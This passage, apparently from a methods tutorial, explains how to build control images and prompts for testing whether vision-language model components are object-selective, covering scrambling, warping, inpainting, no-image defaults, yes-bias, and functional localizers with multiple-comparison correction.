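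A tile size that suits one model may not suit another. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that models with smaller patches were more sensitive to the size of the shuffling grid. Researchers also need to resize a picture before scrambling it, because the tile borders move if the model's software resizes it afterward. A model's response to an intact picture also depends on how the picture lines up with the patch grid. *Patch Is Not All You Need* (2023) shows that simple cropping or rotation considerably changes the sequence of patches. Researchers can measure the effect of alignment by moving the intact mug a few pixels at a time and recording how much a component's response varies. If the difference between its responses to the mug and to a control image is no larger than this variation, it is weak evidence of object selectivity.

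Scrambled images are unlike almost anything in the model's training data. A component may respond weakly to one because the strange input disrupts earlier layers, not because the object's shape is missing. A sparse autoencoder trained on activations from ordinary photographs may also reconstruct activations from scrambled images poorly, so its reconstruction error on the control images is worth reporting next to any contrast between features. For both reasons, at least one control should be an ordinary photograph.

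### Textures and warped objects

Starting the texture synthesis that Echavarria and colleagues used from different noise gives a different texture with the same statistics. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, used this to test a neural network on 15 samples from each of 15 source textures. Many samples are useful because any single texture might happen to contain a shape that the component responds to. A component that consistently responds more strongly to the mug than to its matched textures is responding to more than those statistics, though it could be responding to any closed outline.

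Warping keeps an object's closed outline. The usual method, developed by Stojanoski and Cusack, moves each pixel a short distance along a smooth flow field and repeats this many times. The flow field is made by adding cosine waves with random amplitudes and phases. The resulting transformation is diffeomorphic, meaning that it stretches and bends the picture without tearing or folding it, so a mug becomes an unfamiliar blob with a similar surface and a single boundary. *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences* reports using the published code on 500-pixel images with a maximum distortion of 80 and 20 steps, and keeping the most distorted result.

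Researchers who prefer warping to phase scrambling give two main reasons. The first is that phase scrambling may distort basic visual properties, which is why *The extraction of natural scene gist in visual crowding* included both kinds of control. The second is that, in pictures of isolated objects, warping changes only the object, whereas phase scrambling changes the whole frame. *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones* chose warping for this reason, using pictures of household objects on white backgrounds.

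Warping is not better in every respect, though. It does not preserve the amplitude spectrum exactly, because stretching a pattern lowers its spatial frequency and squeezing raises it. It is also a demanding control for object selectivity, since a warped mug is arguably still an object. *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways* (Freud, Culham and colleagues, 2017) found that lateral occipital cortex responded about equally at different levels of warping, even when people could not recognise the objects. A similar component in a model would pass a test against tiles but fail one against warped images, which would suggest that it responds to well-defined shapes in general.

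Some researchers build unfamiliar objects instead of distorting familiar ones. *The Lateral Occipital Complex shows no net response to object familiarity* made 72 familiar objects from simple three-dimensional parts, rearranged the parts of each to make a novel object, and matched the pixel energy of each pair. *Preserving Harmonic Structure in FPVS‐Oddball* used AI-generated pseudo-objects, which have colour, texture, edges and a coherent shape but which nobody can identify, along with warped versions of them. Comparing responses to mugs and pseudo-objects tests for a preference for mugs without introducing the distortions that scrambling causes.

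Researchers can also keep the outline and change what is inside it. In *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) filled the silhouettes of three-dimensional objects with uniform brightness matched to the original's average. Uniform areas might produce a weak response simply because they contain no features, so the researchers added versions filled with noise and with random blobs. The outline of a mug is often recognisable alone, so this control can show whether a component's response depends on the mug's surface or shading, but not whether the component is selective for mugs.

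### Controls that preserve the scene

None of the controls so far accounts for the background, such as the table under the mug. The simplest control for this is a crop of the background, which Chen and colleagues used in their test of faces in objects. But objects in photographs tend to be sharp and near the centre, while backgrounds are often blurred. Enlarging a small crop to fill the frame also softens it. Cropping the mugs to the same size and enlarging them equally removes the difference caused by enlargement, but not the differences already in the photograph.

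Removing the mug from the picture is a stricter control because it leaves the rest of the scene in place. The researcher draws a mask around the mug, enlarges the mask to cover the shadow and any reflections, and has an inpainting model fill the gap with plausible background.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, built such pairs from COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They kept photographs in which the target was the only object of its kind and covered between 0.4% and 60% of the picture, which left 6,403 objects in 3,560 photographs. They removed each target with the inpainting model LaMa and tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InternVL-3.5 8B on the original and edited photographs.

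A model may report a removed object because the rest of the scene suggests it. In the supplement to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, the models reported the missing object in 56–70% of cases when asked whether it was there, and in 27–45% when asked to choose all the objects present from a list. Some of these answers may reflect a tendency to say "yes" (discussed in the next section) or traces left by the inpainting. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a model identified the object in the original but not in the edited version. Only 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs met this condition for all three models.

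The filter provides good evidence that the models' answers on the remaining photographs depend on the objects themselves, but it also makes the sample less typical. It favours objects that are hard to guess from the scene, so it is more likely to remove a toaster in a kitchen than one in a garden. Researchers who want to know how a component behaves in ordinary scenes should also report results for the unfiltered pairs. Subtraction already removes much of the scene's effect on a component's response, because the kitchen is in both pictures.

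The strictest control replaces the mug with another object of similar size, such as a stapler. A pasted-in stapler may have edges that are too sharp or lighting that doesn't match the scene. Cutting out the mug and pasting it back into the inpainted scene gives both images the same kind of edit. Comparing the mug with a stapler tests only whether the component responds more strongly to mugs than to one other object. Testing whether it is specific to mugs requires a range of objects, including other containers such as bowls.

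### What happens when a model receives a shuffled object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested how much the arrangement of an object's parts matters to a VLM. After the image encoder had processed the intact picture, they shuffled the image tokens just before the language model received them. In one condition they shuffled only the tokens inside the object's outline, and in another they shuffled all of them.

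The localization score measures the overlap between the box that the model drew and the correct box, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score is the percentage of boxes whose overlap exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The classification score is the percentage of objects that the model included when listing what was in the picture.

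| Task and order of tokens | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization, original order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Localization, object tokens shuffled | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Localization, all tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Classification, original order | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Classification, object tokens shuffled | 58.4 | 65.2 | 83.2 |
| Classification, all tokens shuffled | 62.4 | 67.0 | 81.2 |

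Shuffling the object's tokens hardly affected where the LLaVA models drew the box. The researchers also copied random object tokens into the area around the object, and all three models drew larger boxes to match. They conclude that models use object tokens to mark the object's extent, largely regardless of the tokens' order. They describe the effect of shuffling on localization as slight, which is fair for LLaVA, but InternVL's score fell by almost half, so token order does matter for localization in some models.

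Even shuffling all the tokens barely changed classification in any of the models. The encoder had probably already combined information from across the picture, so each token from the mug carried some evidence of a mug wherever it ended up. A component in the language model could therefore be selective for mugs and still respond equally to ordered and shuffled tokens. This makes token shuffling a poor control for object identity, though it is useful for testing whether a component depends on spatial layout. To destroy the object's form, the researcher has to scramble the pixels before they reach the encoder and then confirm that the model can no longer identify the object.

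The same mixing complicates attempts to blank out an object inside the model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens with an average token from ImageNet photographs. LLaVA 7B still identified 19.4% of the objects, and 11.3% when they also replaced the ring of tokens around each object. Those neighbouring tokens may have held information from the object or just useful context. Removing the object from the pixels avoids this ambiguity because the encoder never receives the object.

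The researchers also used 50 of the inpainted pairs to test individual attention heads. They copied the activity of one head at a time from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. Only a few heads had a large effect, mostly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL. If inpainting had changed anything besides the object, the copied activity would also reflect that change.

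### Checking the images before running the contrast

The first check is to compare the brightness, contrast and spectra of the target and control images after the model has resized them. Researchers should measure contrast in the object's area as well as across the whole frame, since phase scrambling can match contrast across the frame while changing it in the object's area. In their main experiment, Lawrence and colleagues similarly calculated the RMS contrast of curved shapes only over the ring-shaped area where the shapes varied. They compared spatial frequencies by correlating the shapes' two-dimensional amplitude spectra. For line drawings, *Low-level and high-level modulations of fixational saccades* compared JPEG file sizes as a rough measure of complexity, and checked that scrambled drawings kept the original's proportions and closed outline.

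A non-significant difference does not show that two sets of pictures match. With 72 pictures in each set, a brightness difference of d = 0.3 would not reach significance at the 0.05 level, yet it could produce a similar preference in a component that responds to brightness. It is better to report the size of each difference and, where possible, adjust the pictures until it is close to zero. Olman, Espensen-Sturges and colleagues (2019), in *Fragmented ambiguous objects*, went further by building pictures from short line segments that were matched in luminance, contrast and orientation but differed in whether an object was detectable.

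Next, the researcher runs both sets through the earliest part of the model. A large contrast there suggests that the sets differ in simple features. For example, Laskar and colleagues used the selectivity index defined earlier to compare responses to synthesised textures and phase-scrambled versions in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The average index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second, so the preference for textures emerged after the first layer. When they gave both layers random weights, the averages were −0.02 and 0.01, which indicates that the second layer's preference came from training. An average can hide units with strong but opposite preferences, so the spread of values matters too.

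In a transformer, this check belongs before the first attention layer, because that layer can already combine distant patches. Before the model adds position information, an aligned tile scramble always passes the check, because it contains exactly the same patches as the original and so produces the same average response over patches. Passing at that stage is therefore not evidence that the scramble is a good control.

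The third check is whether people and the model can still name the object. The people must not have seen the intact pictures. In *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, by González-García, Flounders and colleagues (2018), 19 people correctly named 34% of degraded black-and-white pictures of animals and objects before seeing the originals and 86% afterwards. Freud and colleagues avoided this problem in their warping experiment by showing each person each object at only one level of distortion.

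The model should be tested separately from people, since Qin and colleagues' transformers classified pictures that people could not. The researcher can give it four labels to choose from, as Echavarria and colleagues did with people. With 200 scrambled pictures, guessing gives 25% correct with a standard error of about 3 points, so a score above roughly 31% suggests that the object is still recognisable. If it is, the researcher can use tiles smaller than a patch, or switch to textures or warping, and repeat the other checks.

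Inpainted images also need to be checked for traces of the edit. Some traces are visible up close, such as a leftover shadow, a faint outline or an unusually smooth patch of table, but others are not. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to identify which model had generated a picture. A classifier trained on pictures whose 32-pixel squares had been shuffled was still correct 99.4% of the time, and another trained with 8-pixel squares was correct 92.5% of the time. This shows that generated pixels can have distinctive local patterns, but the pictures were entirely generated, so it is only indirect evidence about small inpainted regions.

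A researcher can check for traces left by inpainting by training a classifier to distinguish inpainted regions from real background. If the classifier succeeds on new pictures, a component of the model being tested could be using the same traces. If the classifier is based on CLIP, it may help to divide each picture into squares and shuffle them first. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) found that shuffling directed a CLIP-based detector towards local artefacts, although it made several other detectors worse.

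Passing all the pictures through the same image autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds them, is unlikely to remove the traces. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, accuracy stayed at 100% after this step. It is better to edit the target pictures too, by inpainting a background patch of the same size and leaving the mug alone. Both sets then contain generated pixels, so a component that responds only to those pixels should show little contrast between them.

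## Controlling for the prompt and the default answer

A model that takes both text and images can give the expected answer without using the object in the picture. The wording of the question may steer it towards that answer, or the answer may be its default, the one it tends to give when the image contains no relevant evidence. If a VLM answers "mug" for 60% of mug pictures and 60% of blank frames, better mug pictures will not fix the problem. The researcher has to vary the prompt as well as the images, and test what the model outputs with no image at all.

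Chen and colleagues did this in the first section's study of pareidolia (seeing a face in something like an electrical outlet). They used FacesInThings, a public dataset in which annotators marked face-like regions and recorded what kind of face they saw. They selected 400 photographs in which the annotators had read the face as non-human and there was room for a background crop elsewhere in the frame. Each region had three controls from the same photograph: that background crop, the region cut into an 8 × 8 grid of shuffled tiles, and a patch of the region's average colour. Six models sorted the regions and controls into five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien and other.

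The study described the categories in three ways. "Bare" gives only their names. "Defined" adds a definition to each name, so that "human" means a human face and "other" means none of the above. "Face-explicit" adds a hint that the crop may contain a face-like pattern and widens the human category to include human-like face patterns.

For a description d and a control c, the study's measure of selectivity is

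Δ = p(region, d) − p(c, d)

where p is the percentage of images that the model labels Human. This is the difference of means from the first section, with a rate of answers in place of an average activation. A positive Δ means that the model answers Human more often when the face-like arrangement is there. These are the results under Defined, in per cent and percentage points:

| Model | Region | Background | Scrambled | Mean colour | Δ background | Δ scrambled | Δ mean colour |
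|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 | +46.8 | +34.0 | +59.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 | −0.2 | −7.8 | −48.8 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | −9.5 | −67.2 | −12.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | −6.8 | −43.0 | −43.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 | −3.5 | +4.5 |

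Some differences are 0.1 off from those calculated from the table's rates because the study subtracted before rounding. The descriptions do not affect ViT-B/16, which takes no text and picks the category whose average example is closest to the input.

As the first section showed, only the controls separate LLaVA-1.5 from Qwen2-VL. SmolVLM's differences are small enough to overlook, but it answered Human for 19 of the 400 regions and only one of the scrambled versions, which gives a selectivity index of 0.90, against 0.40 for LLaVA-1.5. SmolVLM also labels 93.0% of photographs of real faces Human, so its low rate on the regions is not due to a low rate of giving that answer in general.

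### A verdict that depends on the control

Under Bare, CLIP ViT-L/14 answers Human for 58.8% of face-like regions, 24.5% of backgrounds, 67.8% of scrambled regions and 87.8% of mean-colour patches. Its Δ is +34.2 against backgrounds, −9.0 against scrambled regions and −29.0 against mean colour, and none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. Using only backgrounds as the control would suggest a clear preference for face-like regions, but using only scrambled regions would reverse that conclusion.

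This is partly because CLIP always returns the closest category text, however weak the match, so it assigns a category even to a plain patch. The high rate on mean-colour patches may reflect which of five words CLIP matches to an empty image more than anything about faces. Backgrounds, unlike these patches, have content such as leaves or brickwork, which could lead CLIP to choose another category. The +34.2 could then reflect the content of the backgrounds as much as that of the regions.

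Tile edges could also explain the result. In the Defined condition, Chen and colleagues found that drawing grid lines over intact regions raised ViT-B/32's Human rate from 18.8% to 71.8%, so lines alone can have a large effect. But both CLIP models also answered Human 84–98% of the time for phase-scrambled and blurred regions, which have no tile edges, so the edges contribute to the result but are not necessary for it.

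### Rewording the categories

The images in the next table are the same as before. Only the category descriptions differ.

| Model and description | Region | Background | Scrambled | Mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Bare | 11.0 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Face-explicit | 96.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, Bare | 8.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, Face-explicit | 80.5 | 86.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
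| CLIP ViT-L/14, Face-explicit | 16.5 | 10.5 | 81.5 | 27.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, four texts per category | 35.5 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 strongly prefers face-like regions only under the Defined description. Under Bare, its Δ is −5.8 against backgrounds and +5.2 against scrambled regions. Under Face-explicit, it answers Human for nearly everything, and all three differences are slightly negative. A researcher who chose the description that produced the most Human answers would therefore have missed the preference.

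When every rate is close to 100%, there is little room for a positive difference, even if the model's internal processing differs between images. LLaVA-1.5 may still distinguish an outlet from a blank patch and answer Human for both. Chen and colleagues point out that a wider definition of Human can change the rate without changing visual sensitivity. Recording the probability of each answer, as well as the answer itself, would help separate these possibilities.

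CLIP changes in the other direction. The study also tested it with an ensemble, which averaged the vectors of four texts per category and used concrete descriptions for "other", such as household objects without a face. For ViT-L/14, Δ against scrambled regions rose from −43.0 under Defined to +15.8 with the ensemble. In a run on all 4,536 regions, ViT-B/32 assigned 0.5% of scrambled regions to "other" with single texts and 62% with the ensemble. When "other" read only "not a face", a purely negative description that gives CLIP little to match an image against, CLIP assigned 86% of the mean-colour patches to Human.

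The ensemble also rewrote the human category, adding phrases about face illusions and about two eyes and a mouth, so the new "other" may not account for the whole change. The new preference also doesn't hold against the phase-scrambled control. With the ensemble, ViT-L/14 still labels 58% of phase-scrambled regions Human, compared with 35.5% of intact ones.

Rewording can also change the question itself. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Singla, Garg and colleagues asked eleven VLMs differently worded questions about the same 540 images. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on questions that another model had written from the image alone. But human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers for these new questions, compared with 11.7–21.9% for the other rewritten sets, and the new questions were probably harder too. To isolate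 the effect of wording, prompt variants need to ask for the same judgement and have the same correct answer.

### What the model says with no image

Qwen2-VL labelled every mean-colour patch Human under the Defined prompt, so Chen and colleagues gave it the same prompt with no image. It still answered "human", even when they moved that option from first to last in the list. When asked to describe the missing image, it described a person standing in a room with a white wall and a window. It had also described a person in all 20 colour patches the study sampled, so a blank patch and no image are practically the same input for this model.

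Under Bare with no image, Qwen2-VL answered with the last category listed, which was "other" in the original order and "human" when the researchers moved that option to the end. One of its few positive results, a Δ of +8.8 against mean colour under Bare, depends on a Human rate of 0% for the patches, which probably reflects the position of "other" in the list. With "human" last, the patch rate might well be close to 100%, which would make the difference strongly negative.

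Other models also describe images they were not given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions about images. Frontier models of late 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. By contrast, the smaller open models tested by Singla and colleagues answered 40–69% of the study's original questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. How much the text gives away depends on the questions and the models, so a no-image result for one combination does not carry over to another.

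A no-image run should use the same prompt as the run with the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped on all three benchmarks tested. Telling the model about the missing image therefore makes the default answer look weaker than it is in the real experiment. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, leaves the prompt unchanged when it removes the image. It also runs the opposite control on its multiple-choice items, keeping the image and answer options but removing the question. A model that still picks the right option may be relying on the options alone.

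Researchers also use "no image" to mean either a prompt without a picture or a prompt with a blank one. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a black frame, because some models require a picture. The choice of empty input can change a model's answers. When Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions, Gemma-3-12B never chose it for black frames but chose it 78% of the time for pictures mixed with heavy noise. LLaVA-1.5 never chose it at all.

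Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training allows such defaults. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest training loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest possible loss by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the answer to "Is there a mug on the table?" is yes in 90% of training examples, and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss penalises a confident answer to one.

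Their experiments also use wrong images as a control. A blank frame cannot replace these, because a model can reject it and still treat another person's chest X-ray as the one in the question. They showed each question with its own image, a blank black frame, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Before any modification, the ten base models answered 45–88% of the invalid inputs as though the evidence were valid. Training the models to decline such inputs reduced this to 3–18%. After training, blank frames caused none of these errors, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind.

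### Saying yes, and choosing by position

A model may simply tend to answer yes to yes/no questions. Lan and colleagues blacked out objects in photographs from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present. Seven models still answered yes for 67–94% of the blacked-out objects, compared with 93–99% of the intact ones.

Their other figures show that LLaVA-1.5 said yes for 97% of the objects that were present and was 94% accurate overall on a set divided almost evenly between present and absent objects, so it must have said yes for only about 9% of the absent ones. It said yes for 87% of the blacked-out ones. The rest of the scene and the black silhouette, which keeps the object's outline, probably explain that gap, since a general habit of saying yes cannot. Covering the whole rectangle around the object reduced the rate to 71%, and replacing the object with an unrelated one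 reduced it to 63%.

The same check is needed for the inpainted photographs of Schaumlöffel and colleagues, in which models often reported the removed object. A researcher who removes a toaster from a photograph of a kitchen should also ask whether the photograph contains a giraffe. If the model answers yes for the toaster and no for the giraffe, the kitchen is a better explanation than a habit of agreeing, although traces of the edit could also explain the result.

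Accuracy would not reveal this kind of default. On black frames, the models' POPE accuracy fell to 50–57%, and a model would score about 50% on these questions whether it always said yes or always said no.

In multiple-choice questions, a model may default to an option in a particular position. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that shuffling the options lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 43.4% to 37.5% but left Llama 3.2-Vision's almost unchanged. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), which used three shuffles per question, accuracy on misleading items changed by at most 2 points for five of eight models and fell by 11.2 points for another. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, found a change of only 0.33%. Shuffling is worth doing routinely because it takes little effort and its effect is hard to predict.

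### From answers to components

The pareidolia study measured answers, so its results are not direct evidence about components. CLIP's image encoder never receives the text, so each of its components responded identically to a given picture under every description. The classification of scrambled regions still reversed, because the descriptions affected only the comparison between image and text. Qwen2-VL might similarly contain components that respond strongly to face-like arrangements but have little influence on its answers.

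Prompt controls matter for components that can receive the text, which in a generative VLM depends on whether the text comes before or after the image. Many of these models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) notes that when the image comes first, the text cannot affect the keys and values that attention uses for the image tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) found that a question before the image changed the image tokens' activations, and that repeating it afterwards changed them no further. In a model with a causal mask, a researcher who measures image tokens and varies a question placed after them will find a prompt effect of exactly zero because of the mask, so the result is not evidence that the component ignores words.

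A run with no image has no image tokens, so the researcher can measure only components at text positions and needs a blank frame for the rest. If a supposed mug component still becomes active at a text position, the word "mug" is the obvious cause, but the text might also have evoked something like a false image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's activations and attributes image-free answers both to this mechanism and to reliance on the text alone, with a different direction in activation space for each. Either mechanism would mean that the component does not need a mug in view.

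Pairing each picture only with its own question can hide all of this. Here are three imaginary components at the last token of the prompt:

| Component | Mug picture, mug question | Mug picture, bowl question | Bowl picture, mug question | Bowl picture, bowl question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Comparing only the first and last columns gives a contrast of 6 for A, B and C. Comparing all four columns shows that A has a contrast of 4 between the pictures under either question, plus a smaller response to the word. B responds only when the picture and the word are both "mug", and C responds only to the word.

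### A procedure

The same design works for answers and for components:

1. Run every target and control image with every prompt variant. Include one prompt that names the target, one that names another object and one that names neither. For answers, also vary how the options describe the alternatives, and make at least one alternative concrete.
2. Repeat each prompt with no image and otherwise unchanged, and with a blank frame. If the model samples its answers, repeat the run many times: Asadi and colleagues used 200 random seeds per question to map Gemini 3 Pro's defaults.
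3. Shuffle the answer options in every condition, including the no-image run. Use the same orders for the target and control images.
4. Report the raw rate or mean activation for each cell beside the differences. A Δ of zero could come from two rates of 5% or two rates of 99%, and the second pair may be hiding a real preference.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling images.

For the last step, Chen and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 400 images at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculated Δ. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw of an image must include all its controls and prompt variants. Treating 400 images under three prompts as 1,200 independent cases could make an interval for the average too narrow by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7.

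These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images. For LLaVA-1.5, the interval for Δ against backgrounds runs from 41.2 to 52.2 under the Defined wording, while the value under Bare is −5.8. More photographs would narrow the interval, but it still would not include the Bare value. A claim about a model's selectivity across wordings therefore also needs a sample of wordings, and three are too few to estimate how much selectivity varies between them.

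## Finding selective components with a localizer

In a model, a functional localizer runs the same contrast on every component and keeps those with the strongest preference for the target. To find components selective for mugs, a researcher would:

1. Choose the target and control images, and split each set into a selection half and a test half. Photographs of the same scene go in the same half.
2. Run the selection half through the model and record every component's activation at every token position.
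3. Reduce the activations to one number per component per image.
4. Calculate a statistic for each component, usually t or Cohen's d.
5. Correct for the number of components.
6. Keep the components that pass a threshold, or a fixed percentage with the highest scores.
7. Run the test half and report how strongly the chosen components prefer mugs there.

### The LLM Language Network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied a localizer for the brain's language areas to text-only language models. They studied 18 models, ten in each experiment. The target stimuli were 240 sentences of 12 words, and the controls were 240 strings of 12 invented words. They ran Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different variances, on each unit at the output of each layer and kept the 1% of units with the highest t. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units,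 so they kept about 1,310 of its 131,072 units.

They then measured the chosen units' responses to new sentences and new strings of invented words, and to two added conditions: lists of unconnected real words, and sentences with normal grammar but invented content words. In the brain's language areas, sentences produce the strongest response and strings of invented words the weakest, with the other two in between. The models' units showed a similar pattern on average, and they also responded more strongly to sentences than to arithmetic, computer code and random characters. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

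The extra conditions help check for a possible flaw in the original contrast. The researchers cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. Models usually split an invented word into several tokens, so many of the control strings probably ended partway through a word. The localizer used only the activation at the last token, so it could have selected units that merely distinguish whole words from fragments. Such units should respond as strongly to lists of real words as to sentences. The average response of the selected units does not show this pattern, though some individual units may.

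The study also tried localizers for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs. The reasoning localizer compared hard arithmetic questions, with numbers between 100 and 200, with easy ones, with numbers up to 20. A unit that responds more strongly to three-digit numbers would be selected even if difficulty had no effect on it. Keeping the top 1% of units also means each localizer selects some units whether or not the model has a specialised network. When the researchers ablated the selected units, they found evidence of specialisation for reasoning in only three of ten models and for understanding beliefs in four.

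### Choosing which tokens to pool

AlKhamissi and colleagues used activations at the last token for the language localizer and averaged activations over all tokens for the other two. In a VLM, the last token's activations can depend on the prompt as well as the picture.

Averaging activations over image tokens can lead the localizer to different components than taking their maximum. Suppose a mug covers 20 of the 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5's input. Component X has an activation of 10 on those patches and 0 elsewhere, while component Y has an activation of 1 on every patch when a mug is in view. Neither responds to the control images. Averaging over the patches gives X a contrast of 0.35 and Y a contrast of 1. Taking the maximum gives X a contrast of 10 and leaves Y's at 1.

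Averaging only over the mug's patches also favours X, but the researcher then has to use the same patch positions in the control images. The number of positions also affects the maximum, because the highest of 576 noisy values tends to exceed the highest of 20.

Another option is not to pool. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) treated each position in a convolutional layer as a separate unit, even though the same filter operates at every position. Their localizer can therefore find a unit that is selective for faces in one part of the picture. Treating positions separately also multiplies the number of tests, and many of the units are closely related.

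### Correcting for the number of components

The correction described earlier for brain imaging, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, is strict. With 32,768 SAE features and 72 images in each set, a feature needs a d of about 0.8 to pass, so the localizer misses many features with moderate preferences.

Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes often control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the components they keep. The usual method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

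p(k) ≤ (k / m) × q

It then keeps the first k components. With q = 0.05, on average no more than about 5% of these should be false positives. If 1,000 of the 32,768 features pass, the cutoff is p = 0.0015, which corresponds to a d of a little over 0.5. Around 50 of the 1,000 may have no real preference.

Because many units are correlated, the number of false positives can vary widely between sets of images. A researcher can estimate this variation by shuffling the labels "mug" and "control" among the images many times and rerunning the localizer after each shuffle. Shuffling preserves the correlations between units, so the reruns show how many units tend to pass by chance.

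Unlike a fixed percentage, a corrected threshold gives an estimate of how many selective components a model has. A fixed percentage is useful for comparing groups of equal size, as in ablation experiments. AlKhamissi and colleagues used both, choosing units by percentage and describing layers with an index based on FDR. The index is the sum of 1 − p over the units that pass at 0.05, divided by the number of units in the layer. Each passing unit adds between 0.95 and 1 to the sum, so the index nearly equals the proportion of units that pass. Unlike the selectivity index defined in the first section, it barely reflects how strong the units' preferences are.

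### Why the test images must be new

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 units on 20 pictures of mugs and 20 of bowls. None of the units really prefers either object, but each responds slightly more on average to one set because of the particular pictures in it. The ten units with the highest t values will have an average d of about 0.9 on these pictures, which looks like a strong preference. On new pictures, their average d will be close to zero.

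Real preferences also look weaker on new pictures, although they do not disappear. If the units' true values of d varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32, about the same as the error from using only 20 pictures per set, the top ten units would average a d of about 1.2 on the original pictures and 0.6 on new ones.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used the term "double dipping" for selecting and then measuring with the same data. This distorts the measurement and can invalidate the statistical test. Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that their survey of a year's fMRI papers in five leading journals found the mistake at least once in 57 of 134 papers.

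The distortion shrinks as the number of stimuli grows. With 240 stimuli in each condition, as in the language localizer, the top 1% of units would show an average d of about 0.24 even if no unit in the model had any preference. AlKhamissi and colleagues' belief localizer had ten stories in each condition, so the same average would be about 1.3 by chance.

Testing a different contrast from the one used for selection does not remove the bias if the two contrasts share images. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulation of four conditions, A to D. Selecting a region by the contrast A − D favours voxels whose measured response to A is too high by chance. In the selected region, the difference between A and B appeared significant at p < 0.01, although the true difference was zero. Selecting the region with independent data removed this bias. A researcher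 who selects components by comparing mugs with scrambled mugs therefore needs new mug pictures to compare mugs with bowls.

Sorting components into groups can have the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of grouping neurons by their activity before a manipulation. Neurons that started low seem to increase and those that started high seem to decrease, even if the population as a whole has not changed. A researcher could make this mistake by grouping a VLM's components by their response to mugs, training the VLM as a robot policy, and then measuring how each group's response to the same pictures changed.

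An image encoder normally gives the same response to a repeated picture, so a second run on the same images does not provide independent data. The error comes from the choice of pictures, and detecting it requires different pictures. Because frames from the same robot video differ little, each episode should go entirely into one half of the data or the other.

### Category-selective units in image networks

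Prince and colleagues applied a full localizer to AlexNet, which they had trained on ImageNet photographs without labels for faces or any other category. They used Barlow Twins, a method that trains the network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and discourages different outputs from carrying the same information.

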